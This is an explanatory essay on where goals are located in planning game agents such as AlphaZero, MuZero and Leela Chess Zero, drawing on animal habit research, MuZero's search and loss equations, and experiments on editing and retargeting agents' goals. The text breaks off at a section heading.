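# Where goals sit in planning-based game agents and in language models

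## What does it mean for a goal to be somewhere in a system?

An artificial agent is a program that acts over many steps, with each new input depending on what its earlier actions did. People usually describe such a program by its goal, such as winning at chess or fixing a bug in code. That description can be accurate even when nobody knows which part of the program makes it true, but anyone who wants to check or change the goal needs to know. The answer may well differ between two main kinds of agent. Game agents such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which DeepMind built in the late 2010s, learned from a score for winning and choose moves by looking ahead. Developers of language-model agents first trained a model to predict text, then turned it into an agent with further training and written instructions.

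### Basic terms

Both kinds of agent run on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them automatically until the outputs score well. In a game agent, the network usually supplies a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. Reward is a number the agent receives during training for what just happened, such as +1 for a won game. Value is a prediction of the total reward still to come. A strong position in the middle of a chess game earns no reward, but it has a high value because it tends to lead to a win. Search means trying out sequences of actions in a model of the world before acting and comparing their predicted results.

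A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing (pretraining), and may then train it further on examples of good behaviour or with rewards for good outputs (fine-tuning). People steer the trained model with a prompt, the text they place in front of it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) points out that, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, its reply depends only on the weights, the text in front of it and a random draw among the options these leave open. So a language model's goal has to be in the weights, in the text, or in some mixture of the two. A rough way to tell is to open a new conversation with nothing carried over, since whatever disappears was in the text.

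### Three kinds of objective

Suppose a parcel firm trains a new courier by paying a bonus for every signed-for parcel. After a few weeks the bonus stops, and the courier works from a list of addresses on a phone. A colleague who rides along notices that the courier almost never climbs stairs and instead leaves parcels for the upper floors at the corner shop.

The bonus rule is the training objective, which is what the training process scores. The address list is the run-time objective, the quantity or instruction, if any, that the finished system uses to choose an action. "Empty the van without climbing stairs" is the behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what the courier does, even if the courier has never put it into words. On a street of bungalows there are no stairs to avoid, so the courier's behaviour would fit all three.

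These distinctions are adapted from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer. The person who designed it did the optimizing. The paper calls the objective that a trained optimizer uses internally its mesa-objective. "Run-time objective" is a broader term, since it also covers a score that a programmer built in and an instruction that a user typed.

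Hubinger and colleagues note that once training ends, a system's actions depend on what training left in the system and no longer on the training objective. In their toy example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might head for either. Researchers have since produced such cases in trained agents and call them goal misgeneralization.

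### Two views of what a goal is

On one view, a goal is whatever best explains behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the corresponding way of making predictions the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance assumes that a system has certain beliefs and aims, works out what would be sensible given them, and expects the system to do that. Dennett (1977), in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, recounts a chess program's designer complaining about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." People often retell the story with "wants" instead of "thinks". The remark is useful because an opponent who believes it can expect to chase that queen around the board, but nothing in the program means "I should get my queen out early".

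Dennett was arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that having a belief or desire meant having a sentence in an inner code. Dennett imagines a robot, Ruth, whose internal processes copy those of a woman called Mary, and a second robot, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes things differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's actions as well as they predict Ruth's, so Dennett concludes that Sally has them too. He claimed that ascribing a belief or desire to a system does not depend on finding a representation that matches it, though he did not deny that brains or programs contain representations.

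This view can leave open what an overseer needs to know. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an online essay, borrows an example of two tic-tac-toe players that make identical moves. One works out each move by searching, using the rules of the game, and the other looks it up in a giant table. If the rules changed so that three in a row loses, someone would need to change only one line in the searching player, the one that defines winning, but would have to rewrite almost the whole table.

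On the rival view, a goal is a representation that combines with knowledge to guide action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon, and so trains, eats well and turns up on the day. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, they increase their training distances more slowly. If they then learn that stretching prevents injury, they start to stretch, even though nobody ever rewarded them for stretching. Abel and Ho regard this flexible combination with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

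They also show why storing behaviours can't replace storing goals. A rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one detours to one side, while a rat that wants the big cheese and a small pink one detours to the other. A rat that averaged the two routes might walk straight up the middle and miss both small cheeses. A rat that combined the goals first would plan a route through all three cheeses.

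This view also has difficulties, starting with what an observer should expect to find. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If a function *u* ranks outcomes by how good they are, then *a* × *u* + *b* ranks them identically for any positive *a* and any *b*, so two systems can hold different numbers and have the same goal. Abel and Ho also restate a theorem showing that some goals can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its owner will accept left-left or right-right but no mixture. At the second junction, left must have a higher reward than right for left-left to beat left-right, but right must have a higher reward than left for right-right to beat right-left. No such reward can do both, so someone who looked only for this kind of reward inside the robot would miss a definite goal.

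The behavioural view concerns the behavioural objective, and the representational view concerns one way of having a run-time objective. Arguing over which deserves the word "goal" seems to be only a dispute about words. Whether a particular system has a goal in the representational sense is an empirical question, and animal psychologists worked out decades ago how to investigate it.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

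The method is outcome devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters then give it pellets without any lever pressing, paired with an injection that makes it sick, until it dislikes them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something it dislikes.

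If the rat presses less, it must be combining its knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its knowledge that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call this kind of pressing goal-directed. If the rat presses as much as before, even though it would refuse the pellet, they call the pressing a habit, which is a response the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's value. Only further experience at the lever would correct the habit.

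A drop in pressing could have a simpler cause, such as the rat feeling unwell. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for a similar cause, fullness, by letting mice fill up for 45 minutes on one of two flavours of a liquid food. After brief training, the mice pressed less when they were full of the flavour that pressing had earned than when they were full of the other one, so fullness alone could not explain the difference.

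Practice tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, but the amount of practice alone does not determine whether a habit forms. Bouton reports that rats free to press at any time can form a habit after about 360 pairings of press and pellet, while rats that earned pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054. Predictability seems to have mattered instead, because habits formed when every tone brought a pellet but not when only half did. Habit also suppresses goal-direction without erasing it. A change of surroundings can restore it, so a rat that fails the test for goal-direction may still have the relevant knowledge.

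Passing this test does not prove that the animal plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a mechanism that needs less computation, the successor representation, which stores how often each place tends to lead to each later place. The value of a place is the sum, over the later places, of expected visits times current reward. When a reward changes, the values change at once, without planning. When the layout of the maze changes, the stored visit counts are out of date, but a planner that has learned the new layout can still choose well. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to change where actions lead as well as what outcomes are worth.

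Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of this test for machines. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, and then test both without feedback. They expect behaviour alone to show little, because a simple task has many possible solutions. A language model may also produce the textbook pattern because its training data contains a great deal about habits. Their design therefore relies on silencing the pathway inside the network that links the cue directly to the response, then checking whether sensitivity to the outcome returns.

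### Three tests for locating a goal

Put in terms of machines, all this suggests three questions to ask of any part that supposedly holds a goal.

1. *Reading.* Can an observer find the goal there, whether in code, in a prompt or in the network's internal activity?
2. *Editing.* If someone changes what is there, does behaviour change in the way the new goal predicts?
3. *Transfer.* Does the edit still work in situations that played no part in making it?

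Being able to read a goal from a system's internals shows only that the information is present, not that the system uses it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, a reply to Dennett's chess story, notes that a chess program may sit on a disk where the computer's operating software reads it, while the chess player itself only executes it and has no access to it as information. Similarly, an observer might read the position of the cheese from a maze agent's network even though the agent steers by something else. Failing to read a goal is also only weak evidence that it is absent, because it may be in a form the observer did not look for.

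Editing a part of a system shows whether that part has a causal role, provided the edit is the right one. If someone scrambles a chess program's table of piece values and the program starts to lose, the table matters, but the edit has only damaged the program. If someone raises the value of knights and the program begins to give up bishops for knights while still playing soundly, the edit has changed what the program plays for. If an edit has no effect, the part may have no causal role, or another part may be enough to sustain the old behaviour.

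Editing a goal in Abel and Ho's sense, unlike editing a bundle of responses, should also change behavior in new situations. The edited goal should combine with whatever the system knows about them, as the rat's dislike of pellets combined with its knowledge of the lever. An edit that works only in the situations where it was tested has probably changed something closer to a habit. Good performance in new situations is not enough to show that a system has such a goal. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* mentions a maze-solver that keeps its right hand on the wall. It gets out of any simply connected maze, but it contains no representation of the exit that anyone could edit.

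### Why one goal may sit in several parts

Cummins discusses possible causes of the early queen, and these tests give very different results for each. The program might construct the goal "deploy the highest-rated piece" during play, and early in the game that piece is the queen. An observer could read that goal and edit it. Or the program might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upward, going to the next piece whenever none of the current one's moves scores well enough. If its scoring favours aggression, few opening moves score well enough, and the program reaches the queen too soon. Here the tendency comes from the combination of the order and the scoring rule, neither of which refers to an early queen. An engineer could still remove it by changing the scoring, but that would change much else too.

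In Cummins's most awkward case, part of the cause is outside the machine. A chess program has mediocre tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Against weaker opponents, the queen might stay on its starting square. Cummins remarks that the goal of bringing the queen out is really the opponent's in this case, although the flaw is still in the program.

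What a language model pursues may depend on both its prompt and its weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes grid-world tests in which an agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its assigned goal every time. Yet goal-like objects with no use in the task also affected its behaviour. The researchers conjecture that the goal in the prompt was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. If so, someone who read only the prompt would have found a real goal and still mispredicted the agent. MuZero has separate outputs for reward, value and the next move, which its search combines, so after an edit to one output, the others may still steer the search toward the old goal.

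## Where is the goal in AlphaZero and MuZero?

DeepMind's engineers defined success in AlphaZero and MuZero with explicit scores, such as +1 for winning a board game or the points on an Atari screen, and both programs choose their moves by searching through possible futures. AlphaZero's goal is partly in the reward function, the code that assigns those scores, so rewriting that code can change some of what the program plays for. Rewriting it after MuZero has been trained would not change what MuZero plays for, because the finished program never calls the reward function. It compares possible futures using its own network's predictions, and several of those predictions reflect what it learned about scoring.

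### AlphaZero searches with the real rules

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, *p*, and a number, *v*, that estimates how the game will end. Engineers call the separate outputs of a shared network "heads", so *p* is the policy head and *v* is the value head.

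When a game ends, the rules give its result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the outputs were:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the real result. The middle term pulls the policy head towards *π*, the move probabilities produced by the search. The last term only keeps the weights small.

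DeepMind gave AlphaZero's search the rules of each game. The search uses them to compute the position after each move it tries, detect when a game is over and score the result. If a line of play ends in checkmate, the search records the true +1 or −1 instead of the value head's estimate.

Anyone can open the code and find that scoring rule, so it passes the reading test from the previous section. But if someone rewrote the rule so that the player who gets checkmated wins, AlphaZero would still play good ordinary chess, and would try to get checkmated only when its search could reach that outcome. In the opening, nearly every sequence of moves it examines stops at an unfinished position, which it can judge only with the value head. The tic-tac-toe program described earlier could switch goals after a one-line change because it can search to the end of every game.

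The value head also discards the separate chances of a win, draw and loss, which a new goal might need. A dead-drawn endgame and a position with a 50% chance each of winning and losing both have a value of 0. If a tournament gave 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the endgame would be worth 1 point and the other position an average of 1.5, so the program should prefer the second. No formula applied to *v* can produce that preference, because *v* is the same in both positions.

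Each trained network is also specific to one game. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi network can't play Go well.

### One MuZero move, step by step

Atari games provide images and scores but no rules that a search could use. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces the rules with three functions learned together in one network.

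- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that stands for the current situation. In Atari, the observations are the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted immediate reward, *r*, and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy, *p*, and a value, *v*.

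MuZero therefore has a reward head as well as AlphaZero's policy and value heads.

To choose a move, the program runs the representation function on what it has just observed. The resulting hidden state becomes the root of a tree, in which each branch is an action and each node below the root is a predicted later state. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations, 50 per move in Atari and 800 in board games. Each simulation goes down the tree and back up in three stages.

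The trip down is called *selection*. At each state *s*, the program takes the action *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *P* is the policy prior, the probability that the policy head gave the action before any search. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the visits to this action, and *N*(*s*) counts the visits to all the actions at that state. The value of *c* starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. The search can therefore visit an action because earlier simulations that took it went well, or because the policy head gave it a high probability and it has had few visits.

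*Expansion* happens when the trip reaches an action the search has not tried from that state. The program calls the dynamics function once to get a predicted reward and a new hidden state, then calls the prediction function once to get a policy and a value for the new state. It adds the new state to the tree.

In the *backup*, the program retraces its path. For each action on the path it adds up the predicted rewards from there to the new state, plus the predicted value at the end:

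*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹*r*ₘ + γᵐ*v*

Here *m* is the number of imagined steps and γ is the discount. The discount is 0.997 in Atari, which makes later rewards count for slightly less, and 1 in board games. The program averages *G* into *Q* for that action and adds 1 to the action's visit count.

After the last simulation, the program chooses among the actions at the root according to their visit counts. During training it samples, and an action with twice the visits is twice as likely to be chosen (later in training, more-visited actions are favored more strongly). In its matches, AlphaZero played the most visited move. Either way, the final choice depends on *N*, and *Q* affects it only by influencing the visit counts.

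Apart from the discount and a couple of constants, every quantity in this process comes from the network. Even the end of a game gets no special treatment, so MuZero's search can continue past a checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same value from there.

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The position after a move | Rules | Dynamics function |
| Which moves are legal | Rules, everywhere in the tree | Rules, but only for the real position at the root |
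| Points scored along the way | None in these games | Reward head |
| The result of a finished game | Rules | Value head |
| The prospects of an unfinished line | Value head | Value head |
| A first guess at good moves | Policy head | Policy head |

### When the first guess outweighs the better estimate

Suppose a search has made 16 visits at the root, 8 to move A and 8 to move B. Move A has an average result of 0.5 and a prior of 0.9. Move B has a better average, 0.6, but a prior of only 0.1.

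With *c* = 1.25, the factor multiplying each prior is 1.25 × √16 / (1 + 8), or about 0.556. Move A scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1.0, and move B scores 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.556 = 0.66. The next simulation goes to A, even though B's value estimate from the search so far is higher.

If the two averages stayed the same, A would get 31 visits in a row before B got another. A search that stopped after 50 simulations would have visited A 41 times and B 9 times, and the program would very probably play A. A search of 800 simulations would end with B ahead, by roughly 500 visits to 300. So the same network can lead to different moves depending on the length of the search, and in a short search the policy head may determine which move is played. A move with a prior of 0.001 would never be tried, even in a search of 800 simulations, because an untried move starts with a *Q* of 0 and its score would reach only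 about 0.04.

The policy head holds only a tendency to choose certain moves, which is closer to what psychologists call a habit than to a representation of outcomes as good or bad. But because it controls which futures the search examines, it can influence the final move as much as the value estimates used to rank those futures.

### Where the reward goes during training

Real rewards do shape all of this, but only during training. The value head learns to match a target that Schrittwieser and colleagues build from what happened next in a recorded game:

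*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*u*ₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*u*ₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ*ν*ₜ₊ₙ

Each *u* is a reward the game gave, and *ν* is the search's estimate of the value *n* steps later. In Atari, *n* is 10 and the discount is 0.997 per step, which reduces that estimate by only about 3%. The value head therefore learns to predict ten steps of real reward plus an earlier version of the program's estimate of the reward after that. In board games, the target is the final result.

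The program then replays a stretch of the recorded game inside its own model. It starts from a real moment, feeds the dynamics function the next five actions that the player really took, and compares its three predictions with the record at the starting point and after each action:

*l* = Σ [ reward error(*r*, *u*) + value error(*v*, *z*) + policy error(*p*, *π*) ] + λ‖θ‖²

As in AlphaZero, *π* comes from the visit counts of the search. The real reward *u* appears in this formula and in the value target, but not in the search. In the previous section's terms, the game's score is the training objective, and the run-time objective is the sum of predicted rewards and predicted value that the backup computes. MuZero only partly matches the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because programmers wrote the optimizer by hand and the objective was learned in training.

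Board games give no points before the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left the reward error out of MuZero's loss for chess, Go and shogi. They did not train the reward head for these games, so its outputs are meaningless. Everything MuZero's search can use about winning at chess is in the value head, even though the reward head is the obvious place to look for the goal.

### What happens if coins are suddenly worth more?

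Suppose a MuZero agent plays a game where the only way to score is to collect coins worth 1 point each. For simplicity, assume there is no discount and the search looks only one step ahead. Action A collects a coin immediately, so its predicted reward is 1, and it leads to a state with a predicted value of 2. Action B has a predicted reward of 0 but leads to a state with a predicted value of 4. The totals are 3 for A and 4 for B, so the agent chooses B.

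Now an engineer wants coins to be worth 5 points and edits only the reward head. The total for action A becomes 5 + 2 = 7, while the total for action B stays at 0 + 4 = 4, so the agent switches to A. The correct totals are 15 for A, which leads to three coins, and 20 for B, which leads to four. The agent chooses wrongly because the goal is also in the value head, which still counts each coin as 1 point.

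Multiplying every reward by 5 only changes the units of the goal, so it should not change the agent's behavior. MuZero rescales its *Q* values by the highest and lowest it has seen in the tree, so if someone multiplied both the reward and value heads by 5, every choice would stay the same. But the edit changed only the reward head, which created an unintended goal in which coins on the very next step are worth five times as much as coins further away.

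A real change of goal can go wrong in the other direction. If coins become harmful, worth −1 each, and the engineer again edits only the reward head, A's total is −1 + 2 = 1 and B's is 4. The agent therefore chooses B, which has four coins. The correct totals are −3 for A and −4 for B, so it should have chosen A.

Deeper search would fix some of this. If all the remaining coins were one step further on, a search that looked two steps ahead would reach them and use the reward head to value them correctly. But the running averages would still include the shallow estimates, and any coin beyond the search depth would still be given its old value.

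An engineer could also edit the value head. This is simple in the coin game, where multiplying its output by 5 is enough, but hard in almost any other game. If the game also gave 4 points for catching a ghost, a predicted value of 4 could mean four coins or one ghost, and the number alone doesn't show which. The successor representation could handle this kind of change because it stores visits and rewards separately, whereas MuZero stores only the combined total. The value head also predicts what the agent will earn if it keeps playing roughly as before, which is a poor guide to what it could earn by pursuing a new goal. Changing the discount causes a similar problem. An engineer can easily change γ in the search, but the value head will keep predicting the sums it learned, in which a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

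### How much does the search add?

Whether MuZero's moves come mostly from search or from the policy head depends on the game. Editing the numbers that the search compares would at least affect its behaviour in games where it relies mostly on search, but might do very little in games where it relies mostly on the policy head.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tried MuZero on Atari with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing whatever the policy head suggests, and it still performed well. More simulations helped slightly, but only up to about 100. The researchers take this to mean that the policy has absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. But in Go, longer searches kept making the program stronger, up to 10 seconds per move, though it had trained with about a tenth of a second.

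Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this more systematically. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and a simulated humanoid. Each variant used deep search at some stages and not at others. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy was 0% and the full program was 100%, then took the median across tasks.

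| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead, for learning only) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions while gathering training data | 66.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy head should learn | 68.5% |
| For both of these purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and at test time | 100% |

Deep search adds 53 points here, about 44 of which come from using it in training. In a separate comparison without Go, switching search off at test time lowered the average score by 7.4 points. Search at test time made little difference in most tasks but was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum upright. So "MuZero plans" is a fair description of how it plays Go, but for many Atari games it better describes how the agent learned than how it acts.

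Hamrick and colleagues then removed the policy prior by replacing MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the policy head. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when they swapped the learned dynamics for the real simulator. With the simulator, the value head was the only learned part that the search relied on. Sokoban has five actions, so after five steps a breadth-first search has looked at the result of each one and picks the one with the highest value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that followed the policy head. The researchers attribute this to the value head making larger errors about actions that the policy rarely takes.

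The learned dynamics have a similar weakness. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards that the real environment gave. The predictions were very accurate over short sequences, but the error grew with the length of the sequence, even for actions the agent would usually take. The researchers also ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to take it. The error tended to be larger for less likely sequences.

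To test whether such a model could support planning from scratch, He and colleagues removed the value head from the search and estimated the value of each new state by playing random actions from it inside the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with equal probabilities for every action. With equal probabilities, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, it did somewhat better than the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

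In ordinary use, with the value head restored, search improved all three kinds of agent. Besides saving time, the prior seems to keep the search among actions whose results the model can predict. He and colleagues confirmed this in Cart Pole, where the model made smaller prediction errors in searches guided by the prior than in unguided ones. This fits earlier theoretical work they cite, which shows that the visit counts approximate a compromise between high estimated value and staying close to the prior.

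More recently, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) also found that the dynamics network becomes less accurate over longer simulations, but concluded that planning corrects the errors and that MuZero still plays effectively. This is compatible with the earlier findings. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a search like AlphaZero's copes with a faulty network because it averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel. That should work when the network overestimates some positions and underestimates others. But if an agent's value head still assigns positive value to harmful coins, it will consistently overestimate them, and averaging won't remove that error.

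### What the model has no reason to keep

The hidden state may cause a deeper problem than the numbers that have the old goal built in. MuZero's loss doesn't require this state to describe the world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transitions between hidden states have no direct training target, and that MuZero learns them only through the rewards, values and policies predicted at each step.

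The theory behind this goes by the name of value equivalence, which Grimm (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the Bellman update, a basic operation in reinforcement learning. The operation takes a function *v* that assigns a number to every state, and a policy π, and computes a new number for each state *s*:

(*T v*)(*s*) = the expected value of [ *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) ] when π picks the action

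where *r* is the reward and *s*′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and every function in those sets.

In a corridor with a prize at one end and wallpaper that changes colour at random, a model that ignores the wallpaper gives exactly the same updates as the real corridor, as long as the functions in the set depend only on the agent's position. Adding a function that gives blue wallpaper a high number disqualifies the simpler model. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true environment is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that such models appeal to engineers because they can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. It also develops a looser condition that drops the set of functions and requires only that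 the model get the long-run value of each policy right. The paper notes that a simplified version of MuZero's loss puts an upper limit on how far a model can be from meeting that condition, although the models in its experiments did not fully meet it even for the agent's usual behaviour.

Leaving details out of the hidden state is a risk if someone later wants to change the goal. If the prize moves to "wherever the wallpaper is blue", the agent's hidden state may contain no trace of the wallpaper. Editing or replacing the reward head wouldn't help then, because its input would contain no information about the wallpaper. The loss allows this omission, but a hidden state may well carry information that the training reward didn't require, and only an experiment on a particular network would show whether it does.

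Training the model to reproduce its observations as well seems an obvious precaution. Hamrick and colleagues tried this in some experiments and got a slightly more accurate model, but MuZero behaved much the same. They kept the original reward, so their tests don't show whether the extra information would have helped under a new one.

### Giving a trained MuZero a new goal

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, came close to running the rat experiment on MuZero. Their test, which they modelled on work in neuroscience, uses an environment with an exit at each end. At first one exit pays 4 and the other pays 2, and the agent trains until it reliably heads for the 4. The experimenters then cut that exit's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in the area right next to it, behind a one-way passage, so that it can learn about the new reward without ever seeing the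 rest of the environment. Finally they put the agent in the middle and record how much further training it needs before it goes to the other exit.

An agent that combined its map with the new reward would need no further training to change direction. In a small grid world, a simple planner with a learned map and thorough lookahead did change direction at once. Sarsa, which has no map and learns the value of each action directly, kept making wrong trips, equivalent to about 14,900 training steps. A planner with a map but very shallow lookahead made only about 1,700 steps' worth of wrong trips, but it did about as badly as Sarsa when the experimenters added irrelevant details to its description of the world.

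The researchers then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a classic task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa but fell well short of ideal planning. The coin example suggests a likely reason, which is that local training corrects the predictions near the exit, but the value head may still hold the old values for states in the middle, and a search that starts there might not reach far enough to discover the change. This test is easier for MuZero than having a head edited by hand, because MuZero could learn from real experience of the new reward and the whole network could adjust.

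In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an agent facing a new layout with the same reward, such as a maze it has never seen, and one facing a new reward in a familiar world. MuZero did very well with new layouts. On Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate fresh levels, it trained on 30 million frames and beat earlier methods that had used 200 million. The researchers tested new rewards in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up an object. They trained on 45 tasks and tested on others. The techniques that had helped with new layouts helped less there, and the researchers concluded that transfer to new tasks remained a challenge, so an agent that copes well with unfamiliar situations can still be hard to redirect to a new goal.

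The evidence comes mostly from small environments, and no study here rewrote a single head of a large MuZero agent and observed its behaviour. Still, it suggests what a new goal would involve. In Atari, the reward head has to change, which is the easy part. The value head also has to change, and that usually means retraining, because its predictions can't simply be converted to the new goal. The policy head has to change too, or the search will keep returning to the actions the old policy favoured. The best actions under a new goal may be ones the old agent hardly ever took, and the value head and the dynamics are least reliable for those actions. If the new goal depends on something the hidden state left out, the representation has to change as well. Board games have no trained reward head, so the work begins with the value head.

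More search at play time helps with some of this, since it weakens the prior's influence and lets the reward head score more future steps. But Hamrick and colleagues found that raising MuZero's simulations per move from the usual number to 625 lowered its median score by 4.7 points, even on the task it had trained for, possibly because errors in the model compound. Later variants add more parts to retrain. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave MuZero an extra output that proposes a sequence of actions at once, which raised its average score on 26 Atari games from 923% of the human level to 1,054%. Those sequences come from the agent's own past play, so they would also carry over the old goal.

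Some planners accept a new goal at run time, but MuZero does not. A more practical route is to retrain it on stored games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches stored games again with the latest network to produce fresh training targets. In principle, an engineer could relabel the rewards in those games and retrain every head together, at first without playing any new games. The agent would eventually have to play for the new reward, because the stored games would contain only what the old agent chose to do. In 2019, DeepMind could train MuZero on an Atari game from scratch in 12 hours, so starting again may well have been easier than working out what to edit.

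## What have researchers found inside game-playing networks?

DeepMind's engineers labelled MuZero's outputs, so anyone can read its reward predictions directly from the reward head, but the layers underneath have no labels. Researchers have since found representations of future moves, planned routes and object positions in the inner layers of several game-playing networks. In some cases they changed an agent's behaviour by editing these representations. A reader could easily mistake any of them for the agent's goal.

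Suppose a driver wants cheap petrol and types the address of a filling station into a satnav. The route is a plan, the address is a target location, and cheap petrol is the goal. If someone changes the address to that of a library, the driver will end up there, but will still want cheap petrol and will set off again. If the station doubles its price, the driver will choose a different address, which nobody could have predicted from the route or the old address alone.

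### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's method, with a policy head, a value head and a search. Most experiments on it leave out the search and study only how the policy head produces its move. The network keeps a separate block of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each of its 15 layers updates every block. The numbers a network computes while it runs are called its activations.

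Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network works out later moves before choosing the next one. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the full network solved but a weaker version of Leela could not. In one of them, White's knight sacrifice on g6 makes sense only because, after a pawn captures the knight, a rook can deliver checkmate on h4.

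The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece removed. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move's probability fell, that square had been carrying information the network needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but a weaker network's output only a little, so that the test would pick up more than simple pattern-matching.

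In layer 10, patching the follow-up move's target square (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's target square, the most influential square in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that copies information between squares) that often carried information from the follow-up move's target square back to the first move's. Blocking that one connection usually did much more damage than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.

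The researchers also trained a probe, a small model that extracts information from a network's activations. It identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. They chose puzzles where Leela was likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

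Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the same network's look-ahead to the player's third and fourth moves in a line. The fourth seems to be close to the network's limit. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, corrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. But the results varied a lot with the type of puzzle, and the attention head that mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square mattered much less in other puzzles. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had little direct effect, so Cruz couldn't show that the network used this information directly.

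### Winning moves that the network discards

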